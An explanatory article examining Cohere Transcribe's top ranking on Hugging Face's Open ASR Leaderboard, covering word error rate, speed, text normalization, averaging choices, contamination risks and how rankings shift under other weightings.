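# Cohere Transcribe's first place on the Hugging Face Open ASR Leaderboard

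## What Cohere announced and how to read the numbers

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, and is used for captions, meeting minutes and searchable archives of customer calls. Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets, runs a public ranking of ASR systems called the Open ASR Leaderboard. The organisers wrote in a progress report, Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), that the ranking had become a standard for comparing open and closed systems. By 27 March 2026 it covered 86 systems from 26 organisations, according to their paper, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which they have kept updating.

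One of those systems was Transcribe, a speech recognition model that the Canadian AI company Cohere had released a day earlier, on 26 March 2026. It immediately took first place in the leaderboard's main English table.

### The release

Cohere (2026) presented Transcribe as its first audio model. It has 2 billion parameters, the numbers set during training that determine what text the model produces from a recording. It handles 14 languages: English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Greek, Dutch, Polish, Arabic, Vietnamese, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The date in its full name, cohere-transcribe-03-2026, distinguishes it from a separate Arabic version that Cohere released in July 2026, to which the March scores do not apply.

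Transcribe only turns audio into text, and the user has to specify the language beforehand. Cohere notes in the model card, the descriptive page that comes with the download, that the model does not timestamp words or label speakers. It also tends to produce words for background noise, so Cohere advises users to run the audio through a speech-detection filter first.

Cohere published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying, including for commercial purposes. Those who don't want to run it themselves can use Cohere's online interface, which is free up to a usage limit, or rent a dedicated installation by the hour.

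Transcribe is therefore an open-weight model, meaning that others can download and run its trained parameters. Cohere usually calls it "open source", although its product page, *Accurate speech recognition, built for enterprise workloads*, also uses "open-weights". Open-weight is more exact because Cohere describes its methods for balancing the training data as proprietary, so outsiders can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. A bank or a hospital can transcribe recordings without sending them outside its own computers, a benefit that VentureBeat made the focus of its report on the launch. Anyone who doubts the leaderboard result can also repeat the test with a suitable graphics processor.

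Cohere made three headline claims for the model:

- an average word error rate of 5.42 percent on the Open ASR Leaderboard, the lowest of any system there;
- throughput, meaning the amount of audio processed in a given time, up to three times that of similarly sized models;
- an average win rate of 61 percent in human evaluation, where annotators compared its transcripts with those of other models and picked the one they preferred.

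In its launch announcement, Cohere described Transcribe's throughput as "three times higher than similarly sized competitors", but in its documentation it wrote "up to three times faster" than other dedicated ASR models in the same size range. The second claim is much narrower, because "up to" gives a maximum rather than a typical advantage, and "dedicated" excludes general-purpose models that accept speech among other inputs. Both claims cover only models of similar size, and some smaller models on the leaderboard are much faster than Transcribe.

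### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) measures how far a machine's transcript departs from a reference transcript, the text that comes with a test recording and that scorers treat as correct. A scoring program lines up the two texts word by word and counts three kinds of error. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference transcript, the formula is:

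WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the meeting starts at nine tomorrow" and the model returns "the meeting start at nine".

| Reference | the | meeting | starts | at | nine | tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | the | meeting | start | at | nine | – |
| Error | | | substitution | | | deletion |

There is one substitution, one deletion and no insertion, so the WER is 2/6, or 33.3 percent. If the model had also inserted "so" at the front, there would be three errors and N would still be six, for a WER of 50 percent. WER has no upper limit because insertions increase the numerator but not the denominator. Hugging Face's *Evaluation metrics for ASR*, a chapter of the company's audio course, gives the example of a model that outputs ten wrong words for a two-word reference, for a WER of 500 percent.

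WER counts every error equally, which affects how to read all of Cohere's claims. Writing "start" for "starts" wouldn't confuse a reader, while writing "five" for "nine" could make someone miss a meeting, yet each counts as one error. Two models with equal WER can therefore produce transcripts that differ in usefulness. This is the main reason for a developer to also ask people which transcripts they prefer.

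A test set is a fixed collection of recordings and reference transcripts used only for scoring, and it typically holds thousands of sentences. The scoring program adds up the errors across the set and divides by the total number of reference words, so longer recordings count for more than short ones. The leaderboard then averages the error rates from eight English test sets, weighting each set equally, to get the 5.42 percent.

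The score also depends on the accuracy of the reference transcripts. If a transcriber misheard a word, a model that gets it right is marked wrong, while a model that makes the same mistake is marked right. Such errors would hardly matter at a WER of 30 percent, but they matter more as scores approach zero. In the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes one of Transcribe's rivals, says current models have already reached the limit set by annotation errors on several test sets, and gives this as a reason for building its own.

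Transcribe's average error rate of 5.42 percent means about one error in every 18 words. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, the best-known rival, averages 7.44 percent, or about one error in 13 words. In a thousand-word transcript, about six or seven minutes of talk, Transcribe would make 54 errors to Whisper's 74, or 27 percent fewer. These conversions are rough because error rates vary widely with the type of recording. Transcribe's ranges from about one error in 80 words on clearly read audiobooks to about one in nine on company earnings calls.

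### Speed

The leaderboard reports speed as the inverse real-time factor, or RTFx:

RTFx = seconds of audio transcribed / seconds of computing

Hugging Face's *Open Automatic Speech Recognition Leaderboard*, the paper behind the ranking, explains the RTFx scale with two examples. At an RTFx of 1, a system takes as long to transcribe a recording as the recording lasts, and at 2 it takes half as long. Transcribe has an RTFx of 525, so it can process an hour of audio in about seven seconds. The organisers calculate WER and RTFx from the same run, so a developer cannot submit a slow, accurate setting for WER and a fast, less accurate one for RTFx.

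The organisers feed clips to the processor in batches of up to 64, and RTFx measures how quickly all the clips are processed, so seven seconds is not how long one user would wait for one recording. RTFx also doesn't measure the delay before the first words appear, which matters more to someone watching live captions.

An RTFx figure also means little unless the reader knows what equipment produced it. Srivastav and colleagues ran the evaluation scripts on one type of NVIDIA data-centre processor, the A100, and they warn that the absolute values may not carry over to other hardware. For example, the leaderboard lists Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B at 148, while the model's developers measured a throughput of about 1,220 seconds of audio per second, with 128 requests running at once on serving software built for heavy traffic. Both figures are correct, but comparing the developers' figure with Transcribe's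 525 would make Alibaba's model look more than twice as fast, when under the leaderboard's common conditions Transcribe is about three and a half times as fast.

### The rivals

Press reports on the launch, among them The Decoder's *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks*, measured Transcribe against three models.

Whisper Large v3, which OpenAI released in November 2023, is the older open standard. VIPS's reference page *OpenAI Whisper v3 (large-v3)* attributes the model's place in most open transcription software to its open licence and its 99 languages. OpenAI trained it on a million hours of loosely labelled audio and another four million hours transcribed by an earlier Whisper model, according to the *whisper-large-v3* model card. About a third of the open models on the leaderboard use parts of Whisper's design or its trained parts.

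Scribe v2 is a closed commercial service from ElevenLabs, a speech technology company. Customers send it recordings over the internet and cannot download the model. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Scribe v2* markets it for transcribing and subtitling in bulk and lists features that Transcribe lacks, including speaker labels, word-level timestamps and automatic language detection.

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, from January 2026, is the most similar of the three to Transcribe. It is similar in size, and Alibaba published it under the same Apache 2.0 licence. It covers 30 languages and 22 Chinese dialects. Its developers built it on an existing language model, whereas Cohere trained Transcribe from scratch for transcription alone.

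| Model | Access | Languages | Average WER (%) | Errors per 1,000 words | RTFx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | open-weight | 14 | 5.42 | 54 | 525 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | open-weight | 52, with dialects | 5.76 | 58 | 148 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | closed service | over 90 | 5.83 | 58 | not listed |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | open-weight | 99 | 7.44 | 74 | 146 |

The WER and RTFx figures come from Srivastav and colleagues' results for short English recordings. The researchers list no speed for any closed service, presumably because the organisers do not control the hardware those services run on.

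These three are the best-known competitors, but other models came closer to Cohere's score. On the same day, Zoom's closed Scribe v1 system stood at 5.47 percent and a small open model from IBM at 5.52 percent. Cohere's lead is two percentage points over Whisper but only 0.05 points over Zoom.

Cohere's product page advertises "the lowest word error rate available today", but ElevenLabs also claims that Scribe v2 has the lowest rate recorded on industry-standard benchmarks, and illustrates the claim with a different test set. These claims are compatible only if each is limited to a named test. Cohere's first place is in the leaderboard's table for English clips of up to about 30 seconds. Scribe v2 was ahead in the separate tables for long English recordings and for five other European languages.

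### Who checked which claim

The accuracy figure has the strongest support. To join the leaderboard, a developer submits its scores and the scripts that run the model on each test set. The organisers verify the scripts in their own computing environment before updating the ranking. Their paper lists Transcribe at 5.42 percent with an RTFx of 525, so both numbers have support beyond Cohere's own claims. The paper lists author affiliations with Hugging Face, NVIDIA, the University of Cambridge, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but none with Cohere. Transcribe beat models from NVIDIA, Mistral and OpenAI, so favouritism towards Cohere seems unlikely.

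The organisers verify that the model gets this score when run in this way. They cannot tell from running a script what a model was trained on, and Srivastav and colleagues concede that they cannot fully guarantee that no model was trained on the test recordings. Cohere says it checked its training audio for overlap with test material, but that check was internal.

Cohere calculated the "three times" speed claim from the organisers' RTFx values, and the result depends on which models Cohere counts as similar. The leaderboard's figures comfortably support the claim against Whisper Large v3 and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

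Cohere ran the human evaluation and published the result itself. According to the company, trained annotators judged transcripts of real-world audio, looking first at whether the transcripts preserved the meaning and then at invented words, names and formatting. The leaderboard's organisers collect no human judgements, so they have no data to confirm or dispute the 61 percent figure.

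## How the leaderboard turns transcripts into one score

Hugging Face launched the Open ASR Leaderboard in September 2023, and it had drawn more than 710,000 visits by May 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). The leaderboard's method comes from an earlier benchmark by researchers at the same company. In *ESB* (2022), short for End-to-end Speech Benchmark, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush objected that researchers usually tuned a speech recognition system to one dataset at a time. They found ten different ways of preparing the audio and text for ten datasets, one of which wasn't public. A low error rate on one dataset was therefore a poor guide to how the same system would do on another. They proposed testing a single system on eight English datasets, with no special treatment for any of them, and ranking systems by their average error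 rate.

The leaderboard adopted that idea and most of ESB's test sets. ESB's lead author, Sanchit Gandhi, also co-wrote the leaderboard paper. The organisers later dropped one of ESB's eight datasets, Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences from Wikipedia aloud.

In October 2025 Srivastav and colleagues counted 64 models from 18 organisations, including 18 from NVIDIA, 12 from Meta and 8 from OpenAI. In late March 2026 the total was 86, a third higher.

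### Submitting a model

A developer who wants a place in the ranking opens a pull request, a proposed change to the leaderboard's public code that the organisers can inspect before they accept it. The process has four steps:

1. The developer adds a folder with two scripts. One runs the model on a single test set, and the other calls it for each test set in turn.
2. The developer works through a checklist and reports the model's scores on the public test sets.
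3. The organisers run the evaluation themselves and compare their results with the reported ones.
4. The developer confirms the organisers' figures, and the model enters the table.

The evaluation scripts are public, so a rival who doubts a score can check them for settings that favour one model, or rerun the evaluation. Hugging Face says this openness has improved the procedure because outsiders have suggested corrections.

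Developers can also add a small file to their model's page to publish scores without waiting for the organisers. Those scores appear in a separate, unverified list on the test data's page. Transcribe's score of 5.42 percent is in the verified table.

That table ranks models by average WER, lowest first. Speed has its own column but doesn't affect rank. Visitors can re-sort the table by any single test set, which often puts a different model on top, but "first place" on its own means the lowest average WER.

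### The eight test sets

The average combines eight scores from seven datasets, because LibriSpeech supplies two test sets. The details below come from Srivastav and colleagues.

| Test set | Recordings | Speaking style | Hours | Reference transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | meetings | spontaneous | 9 | punctuation and capitals |
| Earnings22 | company earnings calls | speeches, spontaneous | 5 | punctuation and capitals |
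| GigaSpeech | audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | read, spontaneous | 40 | punctuation |
| LibriSpeech clean | audiobooks | read | 5.4 | neither |
| LibriSpeech other | audiobooks, noisier | read | 5.1 | neither |
| SPGISpeech | company earnings calls | speeches, spontaneous | 100 | punctuation and capitals |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | speeches | 3 | neither |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | speeches | 5 | punctuation |

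Speaking style accounts for much of the difference in difficulty between test sets. When Gandhi and colleagues ran five systems on ESB and three optional extra datasets, the lowest error rates were on LibriSpeech, where people read aloud from books in quiet surroundings. Five of the seven hardest test sets contained spontaneous speech, in which people hesitate, restart sentences and talk over each other. The researchers expected good systems to do extremely well on LibriSpeech and kept it as an example of ideal conditions. Its books are old enough to be out of copyright, so the vocabulary is often antiquated.

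AMI is the only one of the eight made up entirely of spontaneous talk. It is easier than a real meeting in one respect, because ESB uses recordings from each participant's headset rather than from a microphone across the room. Hugging Face's *en_asr.esb_eval*, a copy of the ESB data, contains 12,643 AMI test clips from nine hours of audio, an average of under three seconds each. A model therefore has little surrounding talk to help it with an unclear word.

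The two sets of earnings calls, in which company managers present results and answer analysts' questions, have different speakers and transcribers. S&P Global, a financial data company, had its calls transcribed to a professional style guide. Earnings22 covers companies around the world, with speakers from seven language regions. The full collection is 119 hours long, but the short-clip ranking uses only five hours. VoxPopuli also has many non-native speakers because it was recorded at European Parliament events between 2009 and 2020.

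LibriSpeech and the earnings calls make up four of the eight scores, so half of the average comes from audiobooks and investor calls. The average includes no casual telephone conversation. ESB offered two test sets of such speech, Switchboard and CallHome, but only as optional extras because researchers have to pay for them. On CallHome, none of the five systems had a word error rate below 14 percent, even ignoring punctuation and capitalization. A company that wants to transcribe customer calls would learn more from a test like CallHome than from LibriSpeech.

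The organisers limit clips to about 30 seconds because Whisper takes in audio in windows of that length. Many models have to cut an hour-long recording into pieces and join the results, and how they cut it affects both speed and accuracy. Short clips largely avoid this problem, and the organisers test long recordings separately.

### Normalization

The reference transcripts follow different conventions, as the last column of the table shows. Transcribe adds punctuation and capitals by default, but LibriSpeech's references have neither. If a scoring program compared the two directly, it would count "Wished." as a wrong word where the reference has "wished", and the model would lose points for a formatting convention it could not have predicted.

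The leaderboard therefore passes both texts through a normalizer, a program that strips punctuation, capitals and fillers and unifies spelling and numbers before the scoring program computes WER. OpenAI wrote most of it for Whisper. The code that Hugging Face (2022) adapted from it, which may include rules newer than Transcribe's score, works roughly in this order:

- It puts everything in lower case and deletes any text in brackets.
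- It deletes 20 fillers, such as "um", "uh" and "hmm".
- It writes out contractions and titles, so that "can't" becomes "can not" and "Dr" becomes "doctor".
- It replaces most punctuation with spaces.
- It converts number words to digits and British spellings to American ones.

Applied to a single sentence, these rules have the following effect:

| | |
|---|---|
| Before | Um, we can't change the colour, Mr. Chairman. |
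| After | we can not change the color mister chairman |

A model that left out the "um", used American spelling and added no punctuation would get the same perfect score on this sentence as one that reproduced every comma.

The program also shortens numbers. It turns both "twenty million dollars" and "$20 million" into "$20000000", which counts as one word. The leaderboard paper describes the opposite conversion, from "0" to "zero", but the direction makes no difference as long as both texts go through the same program.

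The normalizer's rules are crude in places. It expands "he's" to "he is", so if a model writes "he's finished" and the reference has "he has finished", the scoring program counts an error where there is none. Some of these contractions are ambiguous, according to a comment in the code. The program also does not remove repeated words or false starts. If a speaker says "we we need more time" and the reference keeps both words, a model that writes "we need more time" is marked down for a deletion, though many readers would prefer its version. Srivastav and colleagues suggest that separate tests for verbatim and tidied transcription might be worthwhile, since models differ in how they treat repetitions and false starts.

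Normalization makes the comparison fairer between models with different formatting habits, but it removes things that users care about. A lower-case transcript with no full stops gets the same WER as a capitalized and punctuated one with the same words. A question mark can be the only difference between "you sold the shares" as a statement and as an accusation, and the model has to infer it from the speaker's tone. Normalization also removes filler words such as "um", which a court reporter or a researcher studying hesitation may need. The leaderboard doesn't measure how well Transcribe handles any of this.

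In ESB, by contrast, Gandhi and colleagues counted punctuation marks as words and wrong capitals as errors, because they wanted systems that produce finished text. That was reasonable because they trained each system further on every dataset, so it could learn that dataset's format. The leaderboard instead runs the same released model on all its datasets.

The ESB researchers also measured how much formatting contributes to the error rate, by removing it step by step for their two best systems.

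| Text compared | Whisper-based system, WER (%) | Conformer-based system, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With punctuation and capitals | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| Without punctuation | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| Without punctuation or capitals | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Fully normalized | 7.4 | 7.2 |

Formatting accounted for about 30 percent of the Whisper-based system's error rate. The last step also reversed the order of the two systems, even though their transcripts were the same as before. The gaps at the top of the leaderboard in March 2026 were smaller than the shifts in this table, so a different normalizer could plausibly have changed which model came first.

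### From eight error rates to one average

After normalization, the scoring program computes one WER for each test set. The leaderboard then takes the plain mean of the eight, called a macro-average. Cohere published Transcribe's eight scores at launch. From the highest to the lowest (Earnings22, GigaSpeech, AMI, VoxPopuli, SPGISpeech, TED-LIUM, LibriSpeech other, LibriSpeech clean), they give:

Average WER = (10.84 + 9.33 + 8.15 + 5.87 + 3.08 + 2.49 + 2.37 + 1.25) / 8 = 43.38 / 8 = 5.42

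The three hardest sets contribute 28.32 of the 43.38 points, or about two thirds. In a plain mean, sets with high error rates leave more room to lower the average. Halving Transcribe's error rate on clean LibriSpeech would lower the average by only 0.08 points, while halving it on Earnings22 would lower it by 0.68.

Equal weighting means that the 3 hours of TED-LIUM count as much as the 100 hours of SPGISpeech. Gandhi and colleagues chose it because they had no fair criterion for weighting one dataset more than another, and they followed GLUE and SuperGLUE, two well-known benchmarks for text understanding that do the same. Weighting by hours would make the result mostly a score for transcribing earnings calls, because SPGISpeech accounts for 58 percent of the eight sets' total of about 172 hours.

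Because the average weights every test set equally, a hundred or so words in a small set can move it as much as thousands in a large one. Cohere led Zoom by 0.05 points on the average, equivalent to 0.4 points on a single test set. Assuming about 150 spoken words a minute, 0.4 points is roughly 110 words in TED-LIUM and 3,600 in SPGISpeech. A model could gain or lose that much on TED-LIUM depending on how it transcribes a few recurring names or phrases.

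The leaderboard also gives LibriSpeech more weight than ESB does. Gandhi and colleagues averaged its clean and noisier halves and counted the result once, so that audiobooks would not count double. The leaderboard counts each half as a full set. This lowers every model's average, since LibriSpeech is the easiest material in the collection; under ESB's rule, Transcribe's average would be 5.94 percent instead of 5.42. Neither figure is more correct, but the difference shows that the score depends on the mix of recordings as well as on the model. A user whose recordings resemble only one of the eight sets would do better to look at that set's score.

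### Keeping test recordings out of the training data

All of this assumes that the test recordings are new to the model. If its training data included those recordings and their transcripts, the model could score well partly by having memorized them, a problem researchers call contamination.

ESB had stricter rules than the current leaderboard. Gandhi and colleagues barred developers from using the test recordings in training, even without transcripts. They also released only the audio of the test sets, and developers had to upload their model's output for scoring. Hugging Face's *ESB Test Sets* still includes a copy of the old instructions. Developers now compute their own scores before they submit, which requires the reference transcripts, and Hugging Face provides all the test sets in one public download. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it also lets a developer test hundreds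 of versions of a model and submit the one that happens to score best.

Srivastav and colleagues rely on two safeguards against developers training on the test sets. The leaderboard averages scores from eight sets, so a developer who trained on one would improve only one of the eight scores. TED-LIUM's licence also forbids commercial use, which gives companies a legal reason to keep it out of their training data.

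Neither is very strong when the leading models are this close together. Cutting the error rate on Earnings22 by a tenth would improve the average of a model with Transcribe's scores by 0.14 points, almost three times Cohere's lead over Zoom. The licence covers the dataset, but the talks are also online with subtitles, so a developer who collects speech from the internet could pick them up without opening TED-LIUM. The same is true of LibriSpeech's audiobooks, the parliamentary debates in VoxPopuli and the YouTube videos in GigaSpeech. To catch such cases, a developer has to compare the audio itself, as Cohere says it did. The organisers don't see the training data, so they can't make that comparison or guarantee that a model is free of contamination.

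Developers can also gain an advantage without using the test recordings. Each of the seven datasets includes a training portion, and Hugging Face lists their sizes, from 78 hours for AMI to 4,900 for SPGISpeech, about 9,500 hours in all. Training on these is legitimate, since their makers published them for that purpose. But a model trained on thousands of hours of SPGISpeech learns S&P Global's style guide as well as how managers talk, and only some of that helps it transcribe other recordings. Hugging Face describes a related tactic, in which developers try to raise their average by looking for training data that closely resembles one of the test sets.

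The organisers accept that openness and a standard procedure make the leaderboard useful but also easier to optimise for. Hume AI, which builds voice models, has since reported that several high-scoring open models reproduce reference transcripts from VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech even where the audio contradicts them. In May 2026 the organisers added private test sets that developers cannot download, but the default average excludes them and still uses the same kind of public data as Transcribe's score of 5.42 percent.

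## The 5.42 percent score against its rivals, test set by test set

When it released Transcribe, Cohere published the leaderboard's scores for the model and eight rivals on each of the eight English test sets. The table below covers Transcribe and six of the rivals, with the lowest WER in each row in bold. It shows the standings as of 26 March 2026, and other models have since reached lower averages.

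| Test set | Cohere Transcribe | Zoom Scribe v1 | IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | OpenAI Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | **8.15** | 10.03 | 8.44 | 10.19 | 10.56 | 11.86 | 15.95 |
| Earnings22 | 10.84 | 9.53 | **8.48** | 10.45 | 10.25 | 9.43 | 11.29 |
| GigaSpeech | 9.33 | 9.61 | 10.14 | 9.43 | **8.74** | 9.11 | 10.02 |
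| LibriSpeech clean | **1.25** | 1.63 | 1.42 | 1.61 | 1.63 | 1.54 | 2.01 |
| LibriSpeech other | **2.37** | 2.81 | 2.85 | 3.10 | 3.40 | 2.83 | 3.91 |
| SPGISpeech | 3.08 | **1.59** | 3.89 | 1.90 | 2.84 | 2.68 | 2.94 |
| TED-LIUM | 2.49 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 2.71 | **2.28** | 2.37 | 3.86 |
| VoxPopuli | 5.87 | **5.37** | 5.84 | 5.66 | 6.35 | 6.80 | 9.54 |
| Average | **5.42** | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.63 | 5.76 | 5.83 | 7.44 |

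Zoom's Scribe v1 transcribes only English. IBM's Granite and NVIDIA's Canary Qwen are open-weight models. Canary Qwen came out in July 2025 and also transcribes only English, according to NVIDIA's *canary-qwen-2.5b* model card.

Cohere chose which models to show, and it left out an older and larger IBM model that Srivastav and colleagues list at 5.76 percent, the same score as Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. A model's rank among these seven is therefore not always its rank on the whole leaderboard.

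### The size of each lead

Two common measures of a lead are the difference in points and the relative cut. The difference in points is the rival's average WER minus Transcribe's. The relative cut is that difference divided by the rival's average. It is the share of the rival's errors that a user would avoid by switching to Transcribe, on recordings with the same mix as the leaderboard's.

| Rival | Lead (points) | Relative cut in errors (%) | Test sets on which Transcribe does better |
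|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 of 8 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 0.10 | 2 | 6 of 8 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 0.21 | 4 | 5 of 8 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 0.34 | 6 | 4 of 8 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 0.41 | 7 | 4 of 8 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 2.02 | 27 | 7 of 8 |

Whisper is far behind Cohere Transcribe, and the other five rivals are all within half a point of it. Zoom makes about one more error in every 2,000 words, or roughly 13 minutes of talk, which no reader would notice. The three rivals in The Decoder's launch report have the highest average error rates in the table, so its comparison made the lead look larger than it was.

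The leaderboard's table has no margins of error, but NVIDIA's model card gives a rough idea of how repeatable the scores are. It lists two sets of leaderboard results for Canary Qwen, which differ by at most 0.03 points on any test set (10.45 and 10.42 percent on Earnings22, for example), and their averages differ by less than 0.01 points. If the other models' scores are about as stable, Transcribe's lead of 0.05 points over Zoom would probably hold in a rerun on the same recordings, though it might not hold on different ones.

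### Where the lead comes from

Of the seven models, Transcribe has the lowest error rate on AMI and the two LibriSpeech sets. It is third on GigaSpeech and TED-LIUM, fourth on VoxPopuli and sixth on both sets of earnings calls. VentureBeat reported that only Zoom beat Transcribe on VoxPopuli, but Canary Qwen and Granite also had lower error rates there.

AMI, the set of recorded meetings, matters most because the leaderboard takes a plain mean of the eight test-set scores and the models differ most on AMI. The seven models' scores on it range from 8.15 to 15.95 percent, while on GigaSpeech they all lie within 1.4 points of each other. Transcribe leads ElevenLabs by 3.71 points on AMI but by only 3.24 points when the differences on all eight sets are added up, so ElevenLabs is slightly ahead on the other seven combined. AMI also accounts for nearly half of Transcribe's lead over Whisper.

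Part of the spread in AMI scores probably comes from transcription style. AMI's reference transcripts keep the repetitions and false starts of spontaneous speech, so a model that leaves them out gets a higher error rate even if it recognises every word.

Developers can adapt to this through training. For Canary Qwen, NVIDIA repeated AMI's training recordings until they made up about 15 percent of the data the model saw, and reports that this made the model more likely to transcribe speech verbatim, including repetitions. Hugging Face lists only 78 hours of AMI training audio, against 234,500 hours in NVIDIA's collection, so the model must have trained on the same meetings many times. CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper that Nyra Health adapted for verbatim transcription, also makes fewer errors than the original, averaging 6.67 percent on the leaderboard compared with 7.44, although the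 extra training may have helped in other ways too.

Style can't be the whole explanation, because Canary Qwen is two points behind Transcribe on AMI despite that repetition. Cohere says only that it trained Transcribe on half a million hours of selected recordings with transcripts, plus synthetic data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the 8.15 percent score reflects better word recognition and how much it reflects a match with AMI's transcription style.

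Transcribe's leads on LibriSpeech are small in percentage points but proportionally large. On the clean set, it makes 1.25 errors per hundred words, 23 percent fewer than Zoom's 1.63. LibriSpeech also counts twice in the average.

The earnings calls are the weak spot. On Earnings22 Transcribe makes 28 percent more errors than Granite, and on SPGISpeech it makes nearly twice as many as Zoom. A set-by-set comparison with Whisper makes the pattern clearer:

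| Test set | Transcribe's errors compared with Whisper's |
|---|---|
| AMI | 49% fewer |
| LibriSpeech other | 39% fewer |
| VoxPopuli | 38% fewer |
| LibriSpeech clean | 38% fewer |
| TED-LIUM | 35% fewer |
| GigaSpeech | 7% fewer |
| Earnings22 | 4% fewer |
| SPGISpeech | 5% more |

The headline cut of 27 percent describes none of these sets well. Judging by these scores, a company transcribing investor calls would gain almost no accuracy by replacing a 2023 model with Transcribe, even though Cohere designed Transcribe for businesses. Someone transcribing meetings might halve the errors. The VoxPopuli figure needs some caution because Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* that Transcribe repeats mistakes in that set's reference transcripts far more often than Whisper does.

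A model's score on one test set is only a rough guide to how it will do on others, even with recordings of the same kind. Earnings22 and SPGISpeech both consist of company earnings calls, yet Granite has the lowest error rate of the seven models on the first and the highest on the second. Differences in speakers, accents and transcribers evidently matter as much as the subject of the recording.

### Other ways of averaging the same scores

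The averages below are recalculated from the scores in the first table. The column weighted by hours also uses the amount of audio that Srivastav and colleagues list for each test set. Neither Cohere nor the leaderboard's organisers published these recalculated averages.

| Model | Plain average | Without AMI | Weighted by hours of audio | LibriSpeech counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42 | 5.03 | 5.0 | 5.94 |
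| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47 | 4.82 | 4.3 | 5.94 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 5.52 | 5.10 | 5.6 | 6.00 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63 | 4.98 | 4.5 | 6.10 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.76 | 5.07 | 4.9 | 6.22 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83 | 4.97 | 4.9 | 6.35 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44 | 6.22 | 5.7 | 8.08 |
| *Transcribe's rank* | *1st* | *4th* | *5th* | *level with Zoom* |

Without AMI, Transcribe drops to fourth, behind Zoom, ElevenLabs and Canary Qwen. It then makes 19 percent fewer errors than Whisper, compared with 27 percent fewer when AMI is included.

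Leaving out a model's best set always hurts it, so a fairer check is to leave out each set in turn. Transcribe keeps a clear lead in only two of the eight cases, by 0.25 points without Earnings22 and by 0.12 without VoxPopuli. Zoom overtakes it when either AMI or TED-LIUM is left out. In the other four, Transcribe and its nearest rival are less than 0.01 points apart, which is too close to rank them from scores rounded to two decimals.

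Weighting the test sets by hours of audio puts Transcribe fifth, well behind Zoom, because Transcribe does poorly on SPGISpeech, which has more audio than the other seven sets together. This average isn't better than the leaderboard's, since one set dominates it, but it approximates the error rate across all the test recordings combined. By that measure, Zoom would make about 14 percent fewer errors than Transcribe.

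The last column counts LibriSpeech once, as ESB, the leaderboard's predecessor, did. Under that rule Transcribe and Zoom both score 5.94 percent, so Transcribe holds first place alone only because the leaderboard counts LibriSpeech's audiobooks twice. The organisers chose to do this long before Transcribe existed, so they can't have done it to favour Cohere.

Unlike some alternatives, a geometric mean keeps Transcribe just ahead of Zoom, at 4.27 to 4.29. It multiplies the eight scores and takes the eighth root, so a fall from 2 to 1 percent on an easy set counts as much as a fall from 10 to 5 percent on a hard one. This rewards Transcribe's results on LibriSpeech.

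Transcribe is a strong model under all of these methods, but almost any change to the weights reorders the top few models. The organisers never presented the plain mean as the only sensible choice. Hugging Face wrote in May 2026 that there is no single "catch-all" speech recognition model, and it added switches that let visitors include or exclude test sets and see how each model's rank changes.

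### What "state of the art" implies

Cohere titled its announcement "state-of-the-art speech recognition" and wrote that Transcribe outperforms proprietary and open-source competitors in English. Cohere's main evidence is the model's first place on the leaderboard.

*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026), a paper from a neighbouring field, treats "state of the art" as a relation between a method and a particular dataset, metric, way of preparing the data, computing budget and date. It ranks claims by how much evidence they need. The weakest claim is that a system obtained a certain score, and the next is that it beat certain rivals under matched conditions. It takes more evidence to explain why the system did better, or to show that the gain carries over to new data and to the real task. A leaderboard normally supports only the two weakest claims, which in Transcribe's case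 are the 5.42 percent score and the order of the models on that day.

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Oh (2026) asks whether even the comparison with rivals is as strong as it sounds. Oh found that between 20 and 41 percent of the papers accepted at six large AI conferences in 2025 used "state of the art" or a variant in their abstracts. Researchers usually check only whether a model has a better average, but readers may also take the phrase to mean that the improvement is large enough to matter, that the model wins on most tasks and that small changes to the benchmark wouldn't alter the ranking.

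Oh proposes a simple test for each of the other three expectations. Each test starts from the difference between two models' WERs on each test set. Here, that is the rival's WER minus Transcribe's, so a positive number means Transcribe did better.

**Effect size** shows whether the average lead is large compared with how much the differences vary from set to set:

Effect size = mean of the differences / standard deviation of the differences

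The standard deviation measures how widely numbers scatter around their mean. In 1988, the statistician Jacob Cohen set out the convention of calling an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A comparison fails Oh's test if its effect is 0.2 or below.

**Win rate** is the share of test sets on which the model with the better average also has the better score. A comparison fails if its win rate is 60 percent or below. Oh calls this threshold lenient because other researchers have recommended 75 percent.

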